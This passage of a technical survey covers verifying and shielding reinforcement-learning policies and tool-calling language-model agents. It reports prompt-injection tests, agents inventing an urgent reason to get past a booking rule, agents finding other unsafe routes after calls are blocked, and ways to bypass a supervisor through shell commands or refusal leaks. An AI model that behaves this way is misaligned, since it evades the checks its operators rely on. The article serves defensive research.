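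*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses the tool of the same name to check a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire after about five days and demand is random, so large orders waste donations and small ones can leave patients without treatment. The model's state records the day of the week, the stock of each age and any pending order. The policy is a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, and it can order up to 30 units on weekdays. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, but the Markov chain used to check whether the stock runs out has only 5,209.

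The model checker computed a 2.9% probability that the stock runs out within 200 steps (100 days, at two steps per day) and a 1.1% probability that it reaches the storage limit. In 1.5% of runs, the stock drops straight to zero from five or more units without having been below five earlier. About half of all stockouts therefore happen without a period of low stock in which staff could step in.

Model checking can also handle liveness requirements, which no runtime monitor can. It can compute the probability that a policy *eventually* delivers a package, because the chain describes all the policy's possible runs, including infinite ones.

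The platelet study also shows the limits of checking a policy without correcting it. The best possible policy for the same MDP runs out of stock with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion, so the trained network was far from optimal. Gross could compute that policy because the full MDP was small enough to solve, as was the hospital model in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026). In such cases, a builder could use the optimal policy instead of the trained network. Checking only the reachable states should help most when the full MDP is too large to solve, but neither case study tests that. The probabilities also depend on the accuracy of the model, which in the platelet study used demand figures from a single Dutch blood bank.

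### Bounding a network's outputs

If the inputs are continuous, a program can't check them one by one, so a neural-network verifier examines a whole region of inputs at once. The user supplies a precondition, which describes the region, and a postcondition, which describes the *unwanted* output. The verifier either finds an input in the region that produces the unwanted output or proves that there is none.

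For the hot-water tank, the precondition could be "the valve is closed and the level is above 93 litres", and the postcondition "the network opens the valve". If the verifier proves that the two never hold together, and does the same for the other limits computed from the game, the network always stays in the winning region and needs no shield.

A tiny network shows how the proof works. Suppose a robot computes its speed from a sensor reading *x* between −1 and 1:

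speed = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.5)

Each "max" is one neuron of a common type called ReLU. The speed must never exceed 0.6.

The simplest method computes a range for each neuron. The first neuron outputs between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the speed is at most 1. This bound is too high to prove the requirement because it combines the first neuron's largest output with the second's smallest, which never occur together.

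Linear bounds are more precise. For every *x* in the range, the first neuron's output is at most (*x* + 1)/2 and the second's is at least (*x* − 0.5)/2. Subtracting the second bound from the first gives a maximum speed of 0.75, which is closer but still too high.

The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If *x* ≤ 0, both neurons output 0 and the robot stands still. If *x* ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly *x* and the second at least *x* − 0.5, so the speed is at most 0.5. The requirement holds in both cases.

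Branch and bound splits cases until each has a proof or one yields a counterexample. Exact verification is NP-complete, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten its bounds and computes the bounds on graphics processors. It supports convolutional networks and transformers as well as simpler designs.

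Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. An output proved to stay just within the limit could therefore cross it in practice.

### Following the network over many steps

Whether a robot hits a wall usually depends on a sequence of network outputs, so a closed-loop verifier tracks every state the system could reach over time. It starts with a set of initial states, bounds the actions the network could output in those states, and uses the equations of motion to bound the next states. It then repeats both calculations for each later step. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, every run from the initial set is safe for the number of steps computed.

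The bounds tend to get looser over time. If the verifier draws a box around the possible states at every step, the box includes some states that the system can't reach. The next box must also cover everything that could follow from those states, so a box may eventually include an unsafe state that no real run would reach.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this problem by treating all the steps as one computation in which the network and the equations of motion alternate. Its tool, CLIPPER, can then track how later states depend on the initial one and split cases at any step. On 12 standard problems, CLIPPER proved the requirement for six of the eight systems that meet it and computed the reachable states for the four that don't. The next best tool produced results for eight of the 12 problems.

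These problems are small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of closed-loop verifiers in which no controller had more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The verified system with the most state variables was a simulated quadrotor, which has 12 and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Two tools proved that it reaches a target altitude and stays there within a period of five seconds, or 50 control steps. One took 33 seconds, while the other took almost an hour and had to divide the initial states into 1,024 parts.

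The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. A spacecraft docking problem with only four state variables remained unsolved because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on distance. In tests by Akinwande and colleagues, no tool could verify a discrete-time version of the quadrotor.

How a network was trained can affect verification time as much as its size does. In a navigation task, Sasaki and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture. One tool took 412 seconds to verify the network with standard training and about 2 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of uncertain inputs. Anyone who intends to verify a network should therefore plan for it before training.

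### Shielding only where the network may fail

Verification can also reduce the overhead of running a shield. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents for each of two navigation tasks. In one, Particle World, the five best agents had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs for which each of them would steer into a wall. Such inputs may never occur in a real run, but the same agents did collide in a further measurement, at rates between 0.21% and 0.62%.

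A shield prevented every collision. It changed no more than 11% of the actions, yet it made episodes take 31 to 40 times as long, because it checked 1,000 formulas at every step. Corsi and colleagues therefore use it only where the network might fail:

1. A fast sampling algorithm divides the possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that don't.
2. A verifier checks every region that looks safe. If it finds a counterexample, it reclassifies the region as unsafe.
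3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000 in Particle World, into fewer and larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
4. During a run, the agent calls the shield only when its input lies in an unsafe region.

In Particle World, the shield was active for 29% to 45% of the steps, and the running time fell by 41% to 65% compared with a shield that was always on. In the second task, which simulates a robot without a map, the running time fell by 21% to 71%. But the researchers skipped the verifier in that task to save time, so the regions without a shield were only probably safe.

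Even with this saving, the agents in Particle World took 13 to 22 times as long as they did without a shield. The verification also took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per agent. The method therefore suits shields that are slow to run, because a shield that looks up its answer in a table leaves much less time to save.

### Turning a formula into a reward

In training, by contrast, the requirement shapes the policy from the start. For the requirement "pick up the package, then deliver it", an algorithm builds an automaton with the states Empty, Carrying and Delivered. The automaton runs alongside the environment during training, and the agent earns a reward of 1 when the automaton moves from Carrying to Delivered. Without discounting, the expected return equals the probability of meeting the requirement.

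As with the water tank's shield, the agent must see the automaton's state as well as its own. An automaton that assigns rewards this way is also called a reward machine.

A requirement such as "keep returning to the charging station" is harder to reward, because no finite run can show whether the agent has met it. Some methods use rewards that only approximate the requirement, with adjustable settings such as discount factors. As these settings approach a limit, the best policy for the reward becomes the best policy for the requirement.

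### Why no algorithm can learn every formula with guarantees

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies what guarantees are possible when learning in an unknown environment. The user chooses a permitted error ε and failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a policy whose chance of meeting the requirement is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must be enough for every environment of that size.

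They proved that this is possible only for formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. It is impossible for "eventually reach the goal" and for simple safety properties such as "never enter the pit".

To see why, imagine a robot in a room with two buttons. Each press of the first opens an exit with probability *p*, and each press of the second opens a trapdoor with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot must eventually leave through the exit, so repeatedly pressing the first button succeeds with probability 1, while repeatedly pressing the second always fails.

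Until something happens, the buttons look identical. After *N* presses, the probability that nothing has happened is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the robot can then only guess, which is wrong half the time. To keep the probability of a wrong choice at or below δ, it needs

*N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

For δ = 5%, this is about 2,300 presses if *p* is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if *p* is one in a million. Because *p* is unknown, any number of presses the robot settles on will be far too small in some environment, even if the robot has a simulator that can start from any state.

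The theorem rules out a promise made in advance, not success. When Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms, these did learn good policies, but they needed more samples as *p* became smaller. There are several ways to regain some kind of guarantee:

- **Set a deadline.** If the robot must leave within 100 presses and *p* is one in a million, even the right button succeeds only about 0.01% of the time. Choosing the wrong one therefore costs almost nothing.
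- **Discount the reward.** With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same *p*, a reward of 1 for leaving is worth only about 0.0001 on average, so the mistake again hardly matters. Algorithms with guarantees exist for ordinary discounted rewards, and Yang and colleagues conjecture that discounted versions of LTL are learnable too. But the resulting policy may be poor by the standard of the original formula.
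- **Use what is known about the environment.** If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, 230 presses are enough for δ = 5%. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can rely on the same kind of assumption.
- **Report the error achieved.** An algorithm can stop after a fixed time and state how far from optimal its policy might be. In the worst case the stated error is 1, which says nothing.

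The theorem doesn't apply to a shield, because the shield's guarantee comes from a supplied model rather than from samples. But if the model allows for the possibility that either button opens the trapdoor, the shield has to forbid both, so the robot stays safe but never leaves the room.

### Choosing an approach

The methods differ in what the builder must know, when the guarantee holds and how much of it survives another round of training.

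| Method | What the builder must know | When the guarantee holds | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | a sound abstraction of the environment | during and after training | the same shield still works |
| Model checking | transition probabilities and the policy's action in each reachable state | after training | someone must repeat the check |
| Closed-loop network verification | the network's weights, the equations of motion and the initial states | after training, for a limited number of steps | someone must repeat the proof |
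| Verification-guided shield | the weights and everything the shield needs | after training | the shield still works, but the map of safe regions is out of date |
| Training on a formula | a deadline, a discount factor or a minimum probability | after enough samples, with a permitted error | the guarantee covers only a policy from a new full run |

Rodríguez and colleagues list related advantages of shields: they need no access to the network's internals, one shield can serve several versions of a policy, and computing a shield usually takes less work than verifying a network. A shield is therefore the natural choice for a policy that changes often or whose weights are secret. It is also the only method in the table that protects a physical robot while the robot is still learning.

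Verification suits a small, finished network in a system with well-understood physics, especially if there is no time for extra computation before each action. Its main practical weakness is that it provides no safe replacement for a bad action when the proof fails. The builder then has to retrain and reverify the network or add a shield.

Training on a formula is most useful when there is no reliable model, or when the requirement is to finish a task and occasional failure is acceptable. Banerjee and colleagues consider statistical guarantees insufficient for uses such as autonomous driving, where a single failure can be catastrophic. A builder can combine this training with shielding, using a reward to teach a delivery robot to finish its route and a shield to keep it from hitting anyone.

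## Constraining language-model agents that call tools

A language model has billions of weights, far more than closed-loop verifiers can handle. Many companies also rent their model through a web service and have no access to its weights. Because nobody can prove much about such a network, the remaining option is to constrain its tool calls with a shield.

A shield is also easier to attach to these agents than to a robot. The agent affects the outside world by writing the name of a function, such as *book_flight*, and its arguments, which ordinary software then runs. Each call is a separate event, so a builder does not have to divide a continuous space into cells. All calls can go through one interface, where a program can log them and refuse any of them before it takes effect. The agent chooses which calls to make, but the tool's answer, such as whether a seat is available, is an uncontrollable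 event, like the wind in the drone examples.

These agents also differ from grid-world agents in their actions and observations. A robot in a grid may have only four possible moves, but a payment tool accepts any amount and any account number, so no table can list every permitted call. Many tools return free text, which an automaton cannot take as input.

A post-shield for a robot replaces a blocked action with another one. A language model usually gets an error message instead, and may then repeat the call, look for a way around the rule or give up. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports one study in which enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This finding needs replication, according to the survey.

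### From a travel manual to a game

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, present a shield for agents that have to follow a written manual. Their main example is a short manual for business trips:

- The agent must check the distance before booking anything.
- It may not book a flight if the distance is under 500 km.
- It may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

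An employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

A language model first translates the manual into LTLf. For each route, *checked* means that the agent checks the distance, *short* that the result is under 500 km, and *train* and *flight* that the agent tries to book one. The first two rules become

- ¬(*train* ∨ *flight*) W *checked*
- G(*short* → G ¬*flight*)

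An agent could satisfy both by checking the distance and stopping. The specification therefore also requires F(*train_ok* ∨ *flight_ok*), so a booking must be confirmed before the agent ends the session with the special call *done*. Each route has its own copy of the formulas, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit the agent to book Toronto–Montreal.

MENTOR then turns the formulas into a game between the agent, which chooses calls, and the environment, which chooses the answers. Each game state records what the rest of the session must satisfy. MENTOR uses this game to compute a strategy template, which marks some tools in each state as unsafe and others as progress towards an unmet obligation. At the start, both booking tools and *done* are unsafe, and checking the distance is progress. If the answer is 700 km, booking a flight becomes progress. After a confirmed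 booking, calling *done* becomes progress.

A failed booking does not fulfill the duty. If the manual allows the agent to give up in some situation, the formula has to include that exception.

The rule about business class concerns an argument of the call, so MENTOR handles it outside the game. It stores a condition that allows the class to be "business" only if an urgent reason and the lack of an economy seat have already been established in the session. Before each call, MENTOR checks the proposed arguments against such conditions. If one fails, a constraint solver searches for values that satisfy all of them, in this case "economy". The solver works with formulas over text and numbers, so it does not need a list of every possible value.

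Both checks need structured facts, but the employee's request and some tool answers are ordinary prose. A second language model, the labeller, turns the request into a record with the origin, the destination, the class and "urgent = false". It also assigns each free-text answer one label, such as "500 km or more", from a fixed list. Everything after this step is deterministic.

The whole session then runs as follows:

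| Step | Proposed call | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | book a train | blocks it, since nobody has checked the distance |
| 2 | book a flight | blocks it for the same reason |
| 3 | check the distance | allows it, and the tool answers 700 km |
| 4 | book a business-class flight | blocks it and suggests economy class |
| 5 | book an economy flight | allows it, and the confirmation closes the duty |

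### Feedback in the prompt or masked tokens

MENTOR can deliver its verdicts in two ways. One of them, the prompt shield, works with any model. When it blocks a call, it returns the relevant sentence of the manual and an allowed call, such as the distance check. When it allows a call but a duty is still outstanding, it adds a reminder to the tool's output.

The token shield also acts while the model is writing. A language model writes a tool's name as one or more tokens, which are short pieces of text, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The shield sets a token's probability to zero if the token could only lead to forbidden names. For example, on a 400 km route, where flights are forbidden but trains are allowed, the model can still write "book_" but can't follow it with "flight".

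The shield raises the probability of tokens that lead to progress, much as STARs do for overdue actions. It adds η · *b* to the probability and rescales the distribution, where the counter *b* starts at 1 and grows with each step in which the agent ignores the useful call. Suppose the agent has checked the distance but would check it again with probability 0.8 and book the flight with probability 0.2. With η = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, the probability of booking rises to 47%. If the agent keeps checking the distance instead, the probability of booking rises to 60% and then 68%.

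The token shield constrains each argument separately, so the model can still write a forbidden combination. MENTOR therefore checks the finished call again. Masking also requires token probabilities, which providers of closed models do not fully disclose, and code that matches each model's format for tool calls.

In one task from the experiments, Llama 3.1, a small open model, had to treat a patient with low magnesium, and the manual required it to check the inventory before handing out food. With no shield, it always gave the patient milk without checking. The prompt shield blocked this and suggested checking the inventory, but the model repeated the blocked call instead and never treated the patient. With the token shield, it checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

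### How much MENTOR helped

The experiments measure Pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all five runs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time in independent runs has a Pass^5 of only 59%. The table shows some of the largest and smallest gains.

| Agent | Tasks | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | AgentOrca, healthcare | 0% | 85% | 59% |
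| Llama 3.1 | AgentOrca, bank | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | τ²-airline | 34% | 61% | – |
| Qwen3.6 | AgentOrca, bank | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | τ²-airline | 55% | 64% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | τ²-retail | 23% | 26% | – |

The last gain is smaller than the standard error of about six percentage points, so it could be due to chance. All the agents were small or mid-sized models, so the results do not show how much a shield would help the strongest current models.

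A shield can also make some tasks harder to solve. In the medical domain of the magnesium task, GPT-5.4 mini's Pass^5 rose from 49% to 63%, but the share of tasks it solved in at least one of five runs fell from 95% to 86%. A wrongly translated rule could cause the drop by blocking the correct solution in every run.

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with DynaGuard, in which a language model judges each call; Progent, in which a language model updates the rules during the session; and AgentSpec, which enforces fixed rules. In an office-administration domain, the open model Qwen3 succeeded in 62% of single runs without a shield, 34% with DynaGuard, 66% with Progent, 71% with AgentSpec and 80% with MENTOR's prompt shield. With the stronger Qwen3.6 in the same domain, however, AgentSpec reached 84% and MENTOR 79%.

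Judging by the logs, the suggestions appear to matter a great deal. In one flight-booking task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly demanded the user's confirmation first. In a business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not propose economy class, and five runs ended without any flight. Unshielded agents often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool rejected their first attempt.

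### No proof that the translation is right

MENTOR's verdicts all depend on formulas written by a language model. Anand and colleagues use a loop in which a translator writes the specification and an evaluator invents test sessions, labeling each one as compliant or not. A program compares these labels with the specification's verdicts and returns disagreements to the translator, which can either revise the formulas or contest the label. An orchestrator settles any remaining disagreements.

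Agreement at the end of the loop is evidence only that the formulas fit the invented sessions. If the translator and the evaluator misread a sentence in the same way, the loop cannot detect the error. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the loop does not prove the specification correct.

The failure rate of such translations depends on the model and the target language. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language-model translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In MENTOR's office domain, Qwen3 passed all three runs on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the specification, but on 34% when Claude Sonnet wrote it.

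The labeller can also fail. In the medical domain, Qwen3 passed all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 did the labelling, but on 7% or fewer when any of five untuned open models did, which is far worse than with no shield. With a four-billion-parameter labeller fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's labels, Qwen3 reached 68%. A small labeller can therefore work, but an untested one can make the agent nearly useless.

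### Approvals that an agent can spend only once

Gu and Zhu model the agent's permissions as a Petri net. A Petri net has places, which hold marks, and actions, which remove marks from some places and add marks to others. An action can happen only if the marks it needs are present. For example, when a manager approves a refund, a mark appears in the place "approved". Paying the refund removes that mark, so the agent can't reuse the old approval to pay again.

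An "approved" flag that the agent reads but does not clear would permit any number of refunds. The earlier LTL formula for separate approvals is too strict, because if a manager approves two refunds in a row, it still allows only one before the next approval. The Petri net counts approvals, so it enforces the rule "never more refunds than approvals" for any number of approvals. A finite automaton could enforce this rule only up to a limit fixed in advance.

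A mark can also carry data. If it carries a digital fingerprint of the approved software patch, the agent cannot use the mark to release a different patch.

A proposed call has to pass four checks. An interface must recognise it as an action of the net, a validator must accept its content, the necessary marks must be present, and the supervisor must permit it. The supervisor is the maximally permissive one from supervisory control theory, which treats tool results, human decisions and outside incidents as uncontrollable. Gu and Zhu prove that a supervisor that is safe in the net also keeps the running system safe under four assumptions. They give examples of what goes wrong when each one fails:

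- **The net starts in the right state.** Otherwise, it could begin with an approval that no human gave.
- **Each real step matches the step in the net.** The interface could mistake a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes a test copy.
- **The forbidden states include everything dangerous.** If the modeller forgot leaked credentials, the supervisor won't prevent a leak.
- **Nothing bypasses the supervisor.** The agent could contact the deployment service directly from a command line, or an incident could freeze all releases without anyone reporting it to the net.

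The proof therefore moves the difficulty into the model and the software around it. Gu and Zhu consider the interface most prone to error.

They tested the approach on a simulated agent that releases software and sometimes follows an injected instruction (text that an attacker hides in something the agent reads) to deploy at once. The checks stopped every unapproved deployment, and the agent completed every task. With a classifier that looked only for injected instructions, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised deployment even without injections, because the agent sometimes deployed too early. The agent was a script that always continued correctly after a refusal, so the test does not show how a language model would respond to one.

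### Why refusing less can cost more

Gu and Zhu prove that the maximally permissive supervisor, which seems like the least intrusive choice, can cause arbitrarily more retries than a stricter rule.

Suppose an agent can either answer a customer directly or first open an attachment, which contains an injected instruction to pay an unapproved refund. The agent proposes to open the attachment with probability *a* and to answer directly otherwise. After opening it, the agent proposes the refund with probability *b* and sends the answer otherwise. If a proposal is refused, the agent chooses again with the same probabilities.

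Opening the attachment is safe, since the supervisor can refuse the refund every time. The maximally permissive supervisor therefore allows it. The first call always goes through, and with probability *a* the agent then needs an average of 1/(1 − *b*) further calls before it sends the answer. The expected total is

1 + *a*/(1 − *b*)

A stricter supervisor blocks the agent from opening the attachment. The agent then needs an average of 1/(1 − *a*) calls until it proposes to answer directly. For *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.99, the agent needs an average of 51 calls under the permissive supervisor and 2 under the stricter one. As *b* approaches 1, the first average grows without limit while the second stays at 2, which proves the claim.

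With a budget of 20 calls, the agent runs out and fails its task in about 41% of runs under the permissive supervisor, compared with about one in a million under the stricter one.

The best supervisor depends on how the agent behaves. Gu and Zhu's algorithm starts from the maximally permissive supervisor and also refuses a safe call if admitting it has a higher expected cost than refusing it. In the software example, the agent must run tests and a security scan in either order, but it tends to request deployment right after the tests. If the probability of this exceeds 43/60 (about 72%), the algorithm makes the agent run the scan before the tests.

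If the estimated probabilities are wrong, the agent stays safe but may waste calls. An agent with *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.01 would need 100 calls under the stricter rule and 2 under the permissive one. It is also crude to assume that an agent chooses again with the same probabilities, because a real model might learn from the refusal or repeat the same call until its budget runs out.

### Enforcing rules without solving a game

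Other systems check each call against the rules without computing a strategy against the environment. Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent blocks a call only if every possible continuation would break a rule. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, which is called AgentOrca in the MENTOR experiments. The benchmark includes tasks that the rules permit and tasks that the agent must refuse.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks refused |
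|---|---|---|
| agent without the rules | 91% | 32% |
| rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the refusal rate fell to 45% when the rules were in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. These results show that strict enforcement does not have to ruin an agent's performance, although it did in the study by Dantas and colleagues. However, when Xiao and colleagues ran the same rules over recorded sessions from 23 models, the rules caught only about 75% of the unsafe sessions, mainly because no rule covered the violations in the rest. Two of the three authors work at the company whose open-source software ContrAgent builds on.

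*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks an agent's tool calls against rules. The rules can refer to earlier calls, their results and the current contents of a database. For example, one rule allows a refund only to the original payment method or a gift card. Before a call runs, a constraint solver checks whether some continuation of the session would satisfy all the rules. If none would, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. With open models, it can keep the text before the tool's name and restart from there, but with closed models it has to prompt again from the beginning.

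AgentSpec uses simpler rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response such as rejecting the call. Kamath and colleagues compared the systems on τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer. The table shows the results for the open model Qwen3-32B on retail tasks.

| System | Sessions that obeyed all rules | Tasks completed without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 38% | 26% |
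| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53% |

Agent-C guarantees that models obey the rules it enforces, so the right-hand column is more informative. The benefit was smaller for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 77% of the retail tasks without a shield and 80% with Agent-C. But when simulated customers tried to trick it into breaking the rules, the unshielded model complied in 5 of 17 cases (29%), and Agent-C prevented all of these.

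### A call that passes the rules and loses the game

Many office rules require one step before another, such as "authenticate the customer before showing an order". A rule check and a game solver allow the same actions under these rules, because the agent can always stay safe by not taking the second step. This may explain why systems that don't solve a game do so well on these benchmarks. MENTOR's advantage over AgentSpec could therefore come from its suggestions rather than its game solving.

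The verdicts differ when an allowed call gives the environment a way to force a violation later, as with Gu and Zhu's release agent. No new version may go live while releases are frozen. The agent has an approval, there is no freeze, and it proposes to start the rollout. Once the rollout starts, the company's servers complete it automatically.

A check like ContrAgent's or Agent-C's admits a call if some continuation obeys the rule. It admits this call because the rollout could finish without an incident. But an incident then freezes all releases, and a moment later the servers put the new version live. This breaks the rule, and the check could not prevent it because there was no further tool call to block.

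A game solver works backwards from the violation:

1. A running rollout during a freeze is a losing state, because the servers can complete it.
2. A running rollout without a freeze is also losing, because an incident can start a freeze.
3. Starting the rollout leads to a losing state, so the supervisor must refuse it.

No safe supervisor can let this agent deploy anything. A careful engineer could have written a rule against starting rollouts, but only after noticing the problem. The analysis also suggests a repair. Gu and Zhu split the rollout into preparing the new version and publishing it, so the supervisor can block publishing during a freeze. The agent can then deploy safely, with only two of the model's 32 reachable states off limits.

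### What these shields do not cover

A permitted call can carry harmful content. For example, a manager may approve a software patch without noticing a hidden backdoor in it. Gu and Zhu leave such cases to the validator, which their proof does not cover. MENTOR and Agent-C check a call's arguments, but only against written conditions. The formulas in the travel manual, for instance, cannot be used to check whether an employee's urgent reason is true.

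Refusals can also leak information. An injected instruction can make the agent attempt a protected action, infer something from the refusal and send that to the attacker through a permitted call.

None of these systems controls what the agent writes to a person. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded prompt-injection attacks on 22 models and checked which ones ContrAgent would have stopped. Its rules reduced the attackers' success rate from 18% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, while others worked through its written reply. In the rest of the missed attacks, the malicious calls contained only legitimate argument values. Anand and colleagues also consider MENTOR unsuitable for agents that have to talk to people.

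The shield cannot observe actions taken outside the interface. A tool that runs arbitrary shell commands creates much the same problem within the interface, because its single text argument can contain any program, including one that contacts the payment service directly. Gu and Zhu address this by running the agent in a sandbox and having a trusted program hold all the passwords and keys, so a command that bypasses the supervisor cannot log in.

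## Why verification and machine-learning researchers have worked apart

Gu and Zhu's supervisor for language-model agents uses a theory that control engineers published in 1987. Thirty years later, Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the first shields for learning agents in a paper that doesn't mention the theory. In it, they called the views of safety in reinforcement learning and in formal methods "mostly isolated". Reference lists and surveys support this description but also show that a few researchers worked in both fields from the beginning.

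### Similar devices under different names

Several groups have built devices that limit or overrule an untrusted controller, and most of them chose a new name.

| Name | Date | Early application |
|---|---|---|
| supervisor | 1987 | plants modelled as sequences of events |
| Simplex architecture | 1990s | control software too complex to verify |
| control barrier function | 2007 | systems described by differential equations |
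| reachability-based safe learning | 2014 | a drone that learns to fly |
| shield | 2015 | circuits, and from 2017 reinforcement learners |
| justified speculative control | 2018 | learned cruise control |
| predictive safety filter | 2018 | learning-based control of linear systems |
| action mask | in use by 2018 | games and simulated driving |

Alshiekh and colleagues cite 24 works, including the 2015 paper on shields for circuits and several papers on human teachers who advise a learner, but none on supervisory control, Simplex or reachability-based safe learning. At least one co-author, Rüdiger Ehlers, knew about supervisory control, because he had co-written the 2016 comparison, where he and his colleagues observed that control engineers and computer scientists had studied synthesis "largely separately". So two groups that both prove things about controllers were already divided before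 machine learning was involved.

The conference that published the shield paper in 2018 also published an independent version of the idea. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses a theorem prover to establish which actions are safe in a model of the environment. The agent chooses freely among these actions while a monitor checks that the environment behaves as modelled. If it doesn't, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to return to a part of the state space that the model covers. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by the inventors of shields, cites this work along with Simplex, reachability-based safe learning and the 1987 theory.

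Control engineers had a similar problem among themselves. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, tried to unify their field's methods because differences in terminology had led to "occasional reinvention of existing ideas under neighboring frameworks". The preprint of their review has 119 references but does not cite the shield papers of 2015 and 2017, Fulton and Platzer, Simplex, or Ramadge and Wonham's theory, although "supervisory control" is one of its keywords. It does cite a 2023 paper on barrier functions that Ramadge wrote with two of the review's three authors.

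Reference lists are crude evidence, because authors can leave out work they know. But the two literatures sometimes describe the same system differently. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists SHARP, a planner for self-driving cars, as an application of shielding, while Hsu and colleagues list it as a planner that takes its safety filter into account.

Some papers did connect these lines of work early on. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites both the shield paper and Fulton and Platzer, under yet another name, "formally constrained reinforcement learning". *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) puts shields, reachability filters, barrier functions, theorem provers and action masks in one table. Its literature search returned 620 papers, of which 160 seemed relevant and 47 gave hard guarantees during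 both training and use. The search covered only papers with "learning" and a word such as "safe" or "shield" in the title, so these numbers do not show how common such guarantees are in the whole field.

The table compares 21 general-purpose methods. Two check automata built from temporal logic, three use a theorem prover, and one derives a barrier function from a temporal-logic formula. Most of the others come from control engineering.

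### Two meanings of "safe"

For a verification researcher, a system is safe if none of its possible traces violates the requirement. A common machine-learning definition concerns an average instead. In constrained reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the learner maximizes its expected return while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit *d*:

E[*c*₀ + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + …] ≤ *d*

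Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, follows this definition and returns a cost at every step alongside the reward.

Suppose a delivery robot is allowed an average of at most 0.1 collisions per run. A robot that collides once in every ten runs meets this limit, and so does one that collides 100 times in one run out of a thousand and never in the others. Both violate the requirement "never collide".

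The two definitions require different evidence. A researcher can estimate average performance by running the policy many times, but showing that a violation is impossible requires a proof, because no number of successful runs can rule one out. A verification researcher therefore sees a learning curve as anecdotal evidence, and a machine-learning researcher may see little point in proving a theorem about a robot that earns half the usual reward.

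Hsu and colleagues show that a single formula can connect the worst-case view with a probabilistic one. The formula requires the probability of never failing to be at least 1 − δ. If δ = 0 and every disturbance in the model has some chance of occurring, this is the worst-case requirement. Any larger δ permits some failures even if the model is perfect. They consider that acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner that occasionally bumps into something, but for a self-driving car they warn that a statistical test can miss rare events.

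Krasowski and colleagues report that most research on safe reinforcement learning builds safety into the learner's objective and lets the learner try any action. Such a learner usually becomes safer with training, but has no formal guarantee of safety. They see great potential for this approach where unsafe actions cause no major damage, because the learner doesn't need a model.

### Where does the model come from?

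The most serious disagreement is probably over the need for a model. People often choose reinforcement learning because they cannot describe the environment well enough to program a controller. To use a shield, they must still describe part of the environment and correctly account for everything that part can do. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe reinforcement learning cannot be applied without a suitable model. Fulton and Platzer, who rely on models themselves, write that accurate models of physical systems are expensive to develop and often too complex to verify.

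Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, a system that blocks only unsafe actions needs some information about that dependence.

Verification researchers can also ask what a guarantee would mean without a model. Proving an action safe requires ruling out some behavior, so a model that allows everything, as in the water-tank example, is always correct but cannot be used to prove any action safe.

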